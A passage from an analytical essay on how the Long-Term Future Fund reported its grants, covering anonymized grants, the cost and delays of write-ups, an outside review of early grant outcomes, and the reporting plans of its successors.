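| April 2023 | 16 | 52 of 327 (15.9%) | $1.41 million (11.6%) | 69 of 327 (21.1%) | $2.06 million (17.0%) |
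| May 2023 to March 2024 | 11 | 13 of 141 (9.2%) | $529,819 (9.9%) | 25 of 141 (17.7%) | $790,251 (14.7%) |

Altogether, the fund withheld the recipient's name for 24% of grants in the first period, 37% in the second and 27% in the third. In the last report, Zhang estimated that about 10% of grants were anonymous, which fits only if we count just the grants with no public report.

The apparent rise and fall is weak evidence of a trend. The first period is short, and most of it came before the November announcement. One more private grant would have raised that period's private share by three percentage points. The share may not have been low when measured by money, because the 32 grants listed in the December 2021 report add up to about $306,000 less than the stated total. If the two missing grants account for the difference, they received nearly 15% of the money. The second period was much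 longer and spanned the collapse of FTX. The 52 unreported grants have no dates, so nobody outside the fund can tell whether requests for secrecy rose after the collapse. Among the listed grants, roughly 29% were anonymized before November 2022 and 22% from then on.

The last report was the first to count anonymized grants separately. Some people who would once have asked for no report may have settled for an anonymized one, which would lower the share of grants that went unreported without making the fund more open about names. The total for anonymized grants is also uncertain, because the 25 entries add up to about $1.01 million, not the stated $790,251. Perhaps the entries show what the managers awarded and the total shows what the fund had paid by then.

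Most of the anonymized grants were small. In the April 2023 report, 48 of the 69 were for $30,000 or less, but the other 21 accounted for about three quarters of the money. The largest was $250,000 for a conference. The last report includes an anonymized grant of $275,000 for an AI interpretability research platform. Neither looks much like Bergal's examples of a person worried about a future job or asking for help with their mental health.

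Secrecy can also mislead readers about what the fund supports. When Zhang and colleagues published the last report, a reader asked why almost none of the grants were for AI policy. Someone from the fund replied that few people applied for such grants, and that the link with effective altruism made it difficult to publicise the ones the fund did make. Donors who judged the fund by its named grants would have underestimated its interest in policy.

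Zhang had by then become slightly more sceptical of anonymous grants, and explained why in the write-up of one, a $17,000 stipend for research on the security of new biotechnology. Anonymity was originally meant to protect sensitive personal matters or, less often, research too dangerous to discuss openly. Zhang suspected that some grantees now asked for it just because a public funding source can be annoying. Their reason was understandable, but their anonymity left everyone else less well informed. Zhang also gave the reasons for the grant and the doubts about it, including how heavily the decision had relied on two unnamed outside experts. Another manager, who had seen a draft, disagreed with Zhang's change of mind.

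## What the reports cost, how they were used and what replaced them

The reports left out some reasons because grantees asked for privacy, but many more because the managers lacked time. Habryka published short entries for the November 2019 round and planned to write detailed ones within a few weeks, but he had not done so by April 2020. In EA Funds' report on that month's grants, he explained that the pandemic had disrupted his plans, and that he was giving the fund less time because he had become less excited about the value it could add. He gave himself about a 40% chance of writing longer entries for that round or the next.

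Applications more than doubled between late 2021 and early 2023, and the reports fell behind. On 18 August 2022, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues posted the report on grants from August to December 2021, about eight to twelve months after the payments. The next report, by Bergal and colleagues, gives the fund's reserves as of 3 July 2023, so donors waited about a year and a half to read about the oldest grants in it.

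These delays made the reports a worse guide to the fund's future grants. Bergal estimated that the higher funding bar of late 2022 would have ruled out 28% of the grants made earlier that year. The report that donors read in the summer of 2023 therefore partly covered grants made under a lower bar than the fund was then using.

Waiting did give the managers time to see some results. In early 2022 the fund granted $200,000 to three engineers building Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money on future events. In notes dated March 2022, Zhang described the grant mainly as an investment in the team. In June 2023, too late for a prompt report, Zhang added that the team was doing at least as well as expected, but that the grant's value had become harder to judge because money was now scarcer and $200,000 could have done more elsewhere.

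### Hours of writing and hours of evaluation

No manager seems to have published an estimate of how long a write-up took. Between January 2022 and April 2023 the fund made 275 grants that it could report publicly. If a full write-up took three hours, including checking the draft with the grantee, writing up all of them would have taken 825 hours. The fund received about 1,190 applications in the same months. Habryka said in 2019 that a round of about 100 applications took about 80 hours, and at that rate the managers would have spent roughly 950 hours on evaluation.

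On these assumptions, explaining every public grant in full would have nearly doubled the managers' work. Write-ups that took only one hour each would have added 29%, and one-sentence summaries at five minutes each about 2%. The evaluation rate for 2022 is also a guess. If the managers had become more thorough since 2019, writing would have added proportionally less.

The managers of a sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, made the same trade-off. In their report on grants from May to August 2021, Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues said that detailed reports directly reduced the number of grants they could handle. They had recently published one detailed report and answered questions in public, and they expected further detail to be worth less. However, they also suspected that an extra hour was best spent finding good applicants rather than evaluating existing applications. Published reasons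 can help bring in such applicants by showing people what a fund might support.

Shorter reports also left out information that the managers already had. Michael Aird, a guest manager at the sister fund, had made forecasts about most of the grants he assessed and planned to check them later. He left them out, partly because they needed more explanation than a brief report allowed and partly because some were sensitive. Donors could have used the forecasts to compare his judgement with what actually happened.

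The reports took hours to write, and hostile comments used up more time and goodwill. But a full write-up could make later ones quicker to write. When the fund made its third grant to AI Safety Camp, which brings together aspiring researchers, Habryka wrote that the reasoning was mostly unchanged. He briefly added that more past participants had given him mostly positive reports, and that he now thought projects of this kind mattered more than he had first believed.

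### What people did with the reports

Some readers caught mistakes. One noticed that the November 2019 report listed a novelist's grant as $23,000 in one place and $20,000 in another, and summarised a grant for work in the British Parliament as fiction writing. Habryka corrected both errors.

Another reader noticed that few of the grants were both large and repeated, and asked who was supposed to fund medium-sized organisations. Habryka answered that the LTFF should support a growing project until larger funders could easily evaluate it. He was also open to supporting groups of two to six employees for longer, because he thought they were often too small to be worth Open Philanthropy's attention. The reader doubted that the larger funders were dependable enough for this plan to work.

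Both of these exchanges could have happened if the fund had published only a list of grants. The write-ups were more useful when the managers returned to a grantee. In 2019 Habryka had worried that nobody was working full time on Metaculus, the forecasting site. When the fund gave it another $65,000 in April 2020, he quoted his earlier doubts and reported that, as far as he knew, it now had a full-time champion. He had also come to think it had significant advantages over its main competitor. Donors could see which of his concerns had changed, although they were relying on his account of the progress.

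The fund took longer to report on Alexander Turner. It made several more grants to him after 2019, but published no reasons for them until 2023, when the managers approved $220,000 for another year of research. Habryka then explained the whole series together. He still disagreed with Turner's choice of research directions, but thought these were probably among the best grants the fund had made in recent years, because Turner had found more of interest in those directions than Habryka had expected. Habryka wanted to explain how the research had changed his mind, but said he had neither the space nor the time, so donors saw little of his evidence.

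### An outside check on the grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere tried to find out how the fund's early grants had gone. Ozzie Gooen, who was interested in having more effective altruism projects evaluated, had suggested the work. Sempere chose the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, whose grantees had had at least two years to produce something. He searched briefly for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and followed up with a few of them. He aimed for "80% of value in 20% of the time", and partly wanted to see how much an outsider could discover with little help.

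He sorted 23 grants into five classes:

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Did better than expected | 6 (26%) | $178,500 (22%) |
| Did about as well as expected | 5 (22%) | $147,250 (18%) |
| Fell short of hopes | 3 (13%) | $80,000 (10%) |
| Failed | 3 (13%) | $110,000 (14%) |
| Too little found to judge | 6 (26%) | $287,900 (36%) |

He left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. He also declined to judge people on things they had told him when they didn't expect to be evaluated.

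Sempere published his assessments of two grants as examples. One was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated the cost at about seven cents a view, or perhaps 30 cents after allowing for Miles's other income, and rated the grant more successful than expected. He acknowledged that views mattered less than whether the videos led people to become researchers or donors, which he could not measure.

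The other example was a $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow. Its organiser told Sempere that the money had kept it open until 2020, and that it had since become financially independent and moved its events online. Sempere found the centre hard to assess as a non-Russian, and relied largely on the organiser's report in judging that the grant had been as successful as expected.

Sempere summed up his results as a 30 to 40% success rate, which he found intuitively disappointing, though he thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. His table suggests a somewhat higher rate, since 11 of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, and these made up 41% of the money. Excluding the six grants about which he found little would raise the 48% to 65%. Sempere was at first inclined to count a lack of information as failure, but when he followed up on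 some grantees, he learned that they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

A reader of the review pointed out that a success rate means little if nobody can see what counted as a failure, and that donors would need other funders' rates to tell whether this one was good. The objection is strong because Sempere measured success against expectations, so a modest project that carried on could score as well as an ambitious one that achieved far more. A fund could raise its rate by choosing safer grants, even if it did less good. Someone involved in the project replied that it was a first step and wasn't meant to help donors choose between funds.

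The same reader asked which kinds of grant had done well. Sempere answered that individuals had done better than organisations, though there were few organisations, and that conferences and workshops had generally gone well. Most researchers with a clear direction had also done well, but he admitted that he might be calling a plan vague because it had failed. People who had already done similar work did significantly better. This suggests that people could prove themselves through unpaid work before they get a grant, though Sempere noted that this has drawbacks.

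Sempere worked from the published descriptions and reasons, without the applications, and found the reasoning behind some grants unclear despite the longer write-ups. He did not report whether the grants that managers had doubted turned out worse than the ones they had praised. That comparison would have tested the write-ups more directly than an overall success rate.

He assessed each grant in writing but shared the full set only privately. Some of the fund's managers were among those who saw it, and a few of them found it at least somewhat useful. He thought that public criticism could hurt people who had taken reasonable risks, and that his quick judgements might be wrong. This was considerate, but it meant donors could not check how he had classified 21 of the 23 grants.

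### Cheaper ways to inform donors

EA Funds launched its public grants database to save time. In the announcement, it called the payout reports excellent but said that they took too long and that managers should spend their limited hours evaluating applications. New entries would generally appear soon after a fund paid a grant. Donors can use the database to see where the money went, and applicants can see what sort of project is within a fund's scope. The database doesn't show the managers' doubts, their ties to a grantee, or whether they disagreed.

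For the report on grants to March 2024, Zhang and colleagues listed the public grants and explained seven at greater length. Those seven had received about $360,000, or 7% of the money paid out. Zhang, who had by then joined EA Funds full time, could report outcomes for some of them. Gabriel Mukobi, a master's student whose tuition the fund was paying, had got into four of six PhD programmes and was graduating early, so would not need the whole grant. Zhang and colleagues praised Robert Miles's videos but criticised the lack of new ones for most of the previous year, and they judged Miles's other projects less valuable than the videos.

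Having one author write every entry was a drawback when the subject was technical. The fund had supported researchers who were trying to find interpretable patterns inside language models, and Zhang described their work as part of some of the most meaningful progress in AI safety in 2023. A senior researcher who saw a draft strongly disagreed, arguing that similar work by the AI company Anthropic was much more valuable. Zhang published the objection and admitted to lacking the expertise to settle it, but donors still did not get an expert's reasons for the grant.

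The seven grants are also a limited guide to the other 134, because Zhang chose ones that seemed interesting and that covered a wide range of the fund's work. They may be better than the rest, or just easier to write about. Seven grants chosen at random would have taken about as much writing and given donors a fairer sample.

A fund pays for its best applications first, so an extra donation goes to projects near the funding cutoff, which are usually weaker than the average grant. Donors therefore could not learn what their own money would buy even from a fair sample of past grants. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund tried to show them projects near the cutoff. Parikh ranked six months of applications by score and worked out how far down the list different budgets would reach. Parikh and Zhang then picked applications at random from each budget band, and Zhang altered and blended them into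 fictional ones.

With about $5 million to spend over six months, the fund might pay $15,000 to translate a series of blog posts into Spanish. With $7.5 million, it might also give $85,000 to a computer scientist whose earlier grant had produced no substantial results. With $10 million, it might spend $2,000 to send a student to present a paper that the managers did not think particularly important. Zhang also described a typical borderline applicant as a recent graduate of a leading university who has some relevant experience but proposes research that the managers do not find compelling.

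The invented grants protected applicants' privacy and let donors see projects that the fund would turn down without more money. But the short descriptions included little about the applicants, although the managers gave a lot of weight to whether a person suited a project. Donors also had to trust that the blending had not made the examples look better or worse. One reader noticed that because Parikh and Zhang gave every application an equal chance of being sampled, small grants would appear more often than their share of the money justified.

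The fund later published examples of hypothetical grants that it had narrowly rejected, but these also went out of date. By the March 2024 report, the fund's bar for funding had fallen, and Zhang told donors to read the examples as grants it would narrowly accept.

### Reporting after the LTFF

After the LTFF closed, EA Funds gave its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, a full-time head and more ambitious reporting plans. The new fund will keep using the public grants database and intends to publish a quarterly report with breakdowns by cause area and grant size, an assessment of impact, and representative write-ups of its reasons for some grants. Private grants will count towards the totals but will not appear in the database. If the breakdowns include private grants by cause area, donors will learn more about those grants than the LTFF usually disclosed, but they still won't learn why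 the fund made them.

The team asked people to judge it by these reports rather than by its launch announcement. It promised the first one before the end of 2026, and none seems to have appeared by early December. A full-time team has more hours for writing than the LTFF's part-time managers had, but if applications grow as quickly, it will also have to choose between writing reports and evaluating applications.

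In 2026 Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, a platform where several funders share applications and split the cost of grants. Evaluators rank the projects they would fund, and each funder decides which evaluators to follow. Habryka strongly encourages evaluators to explain their rankings but does not require it. They also have a financial reason to do so, because they receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them, and funders are more likely to follow an evaluator whose reasoning they can read.

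Funders and other evaluators can see an evaluator's ranking by default. Evaluators can restrict their written explanations to a smaller group, and Habryka expects more of them to do this if the platform grows. This lets them write frankly about a grantee without the risk that a future employer will find their doubts. Funders can also see more than LTFF donors could. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, everyone with a funder's or evaluator's role can see applications by default, so funders can see the projects that nobody chose.

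Habryka suggests that a funder who does not already trust an evaluator set aside about ten hours to read evaluations and follow the debates, or about 50 hours to choose projects without relying on evaluators. He also asks that new funders have a substantial chance of giving at least $50,000 in the coming round, which excludes most people who made small donations to the LTFF.

Some of those donors' money went through the platform anyway. EA Funds planned for the LTFF's managers to distribute their share of the remaining balance mainly in the first Lightcone Commons round. By mid-November 2026 the platform had decided that round's grants and published a report on them. A former LTFF donor would normally have to join as a funder to read the evaluators' own explanations, though an evaluator could choose to share them more widely.
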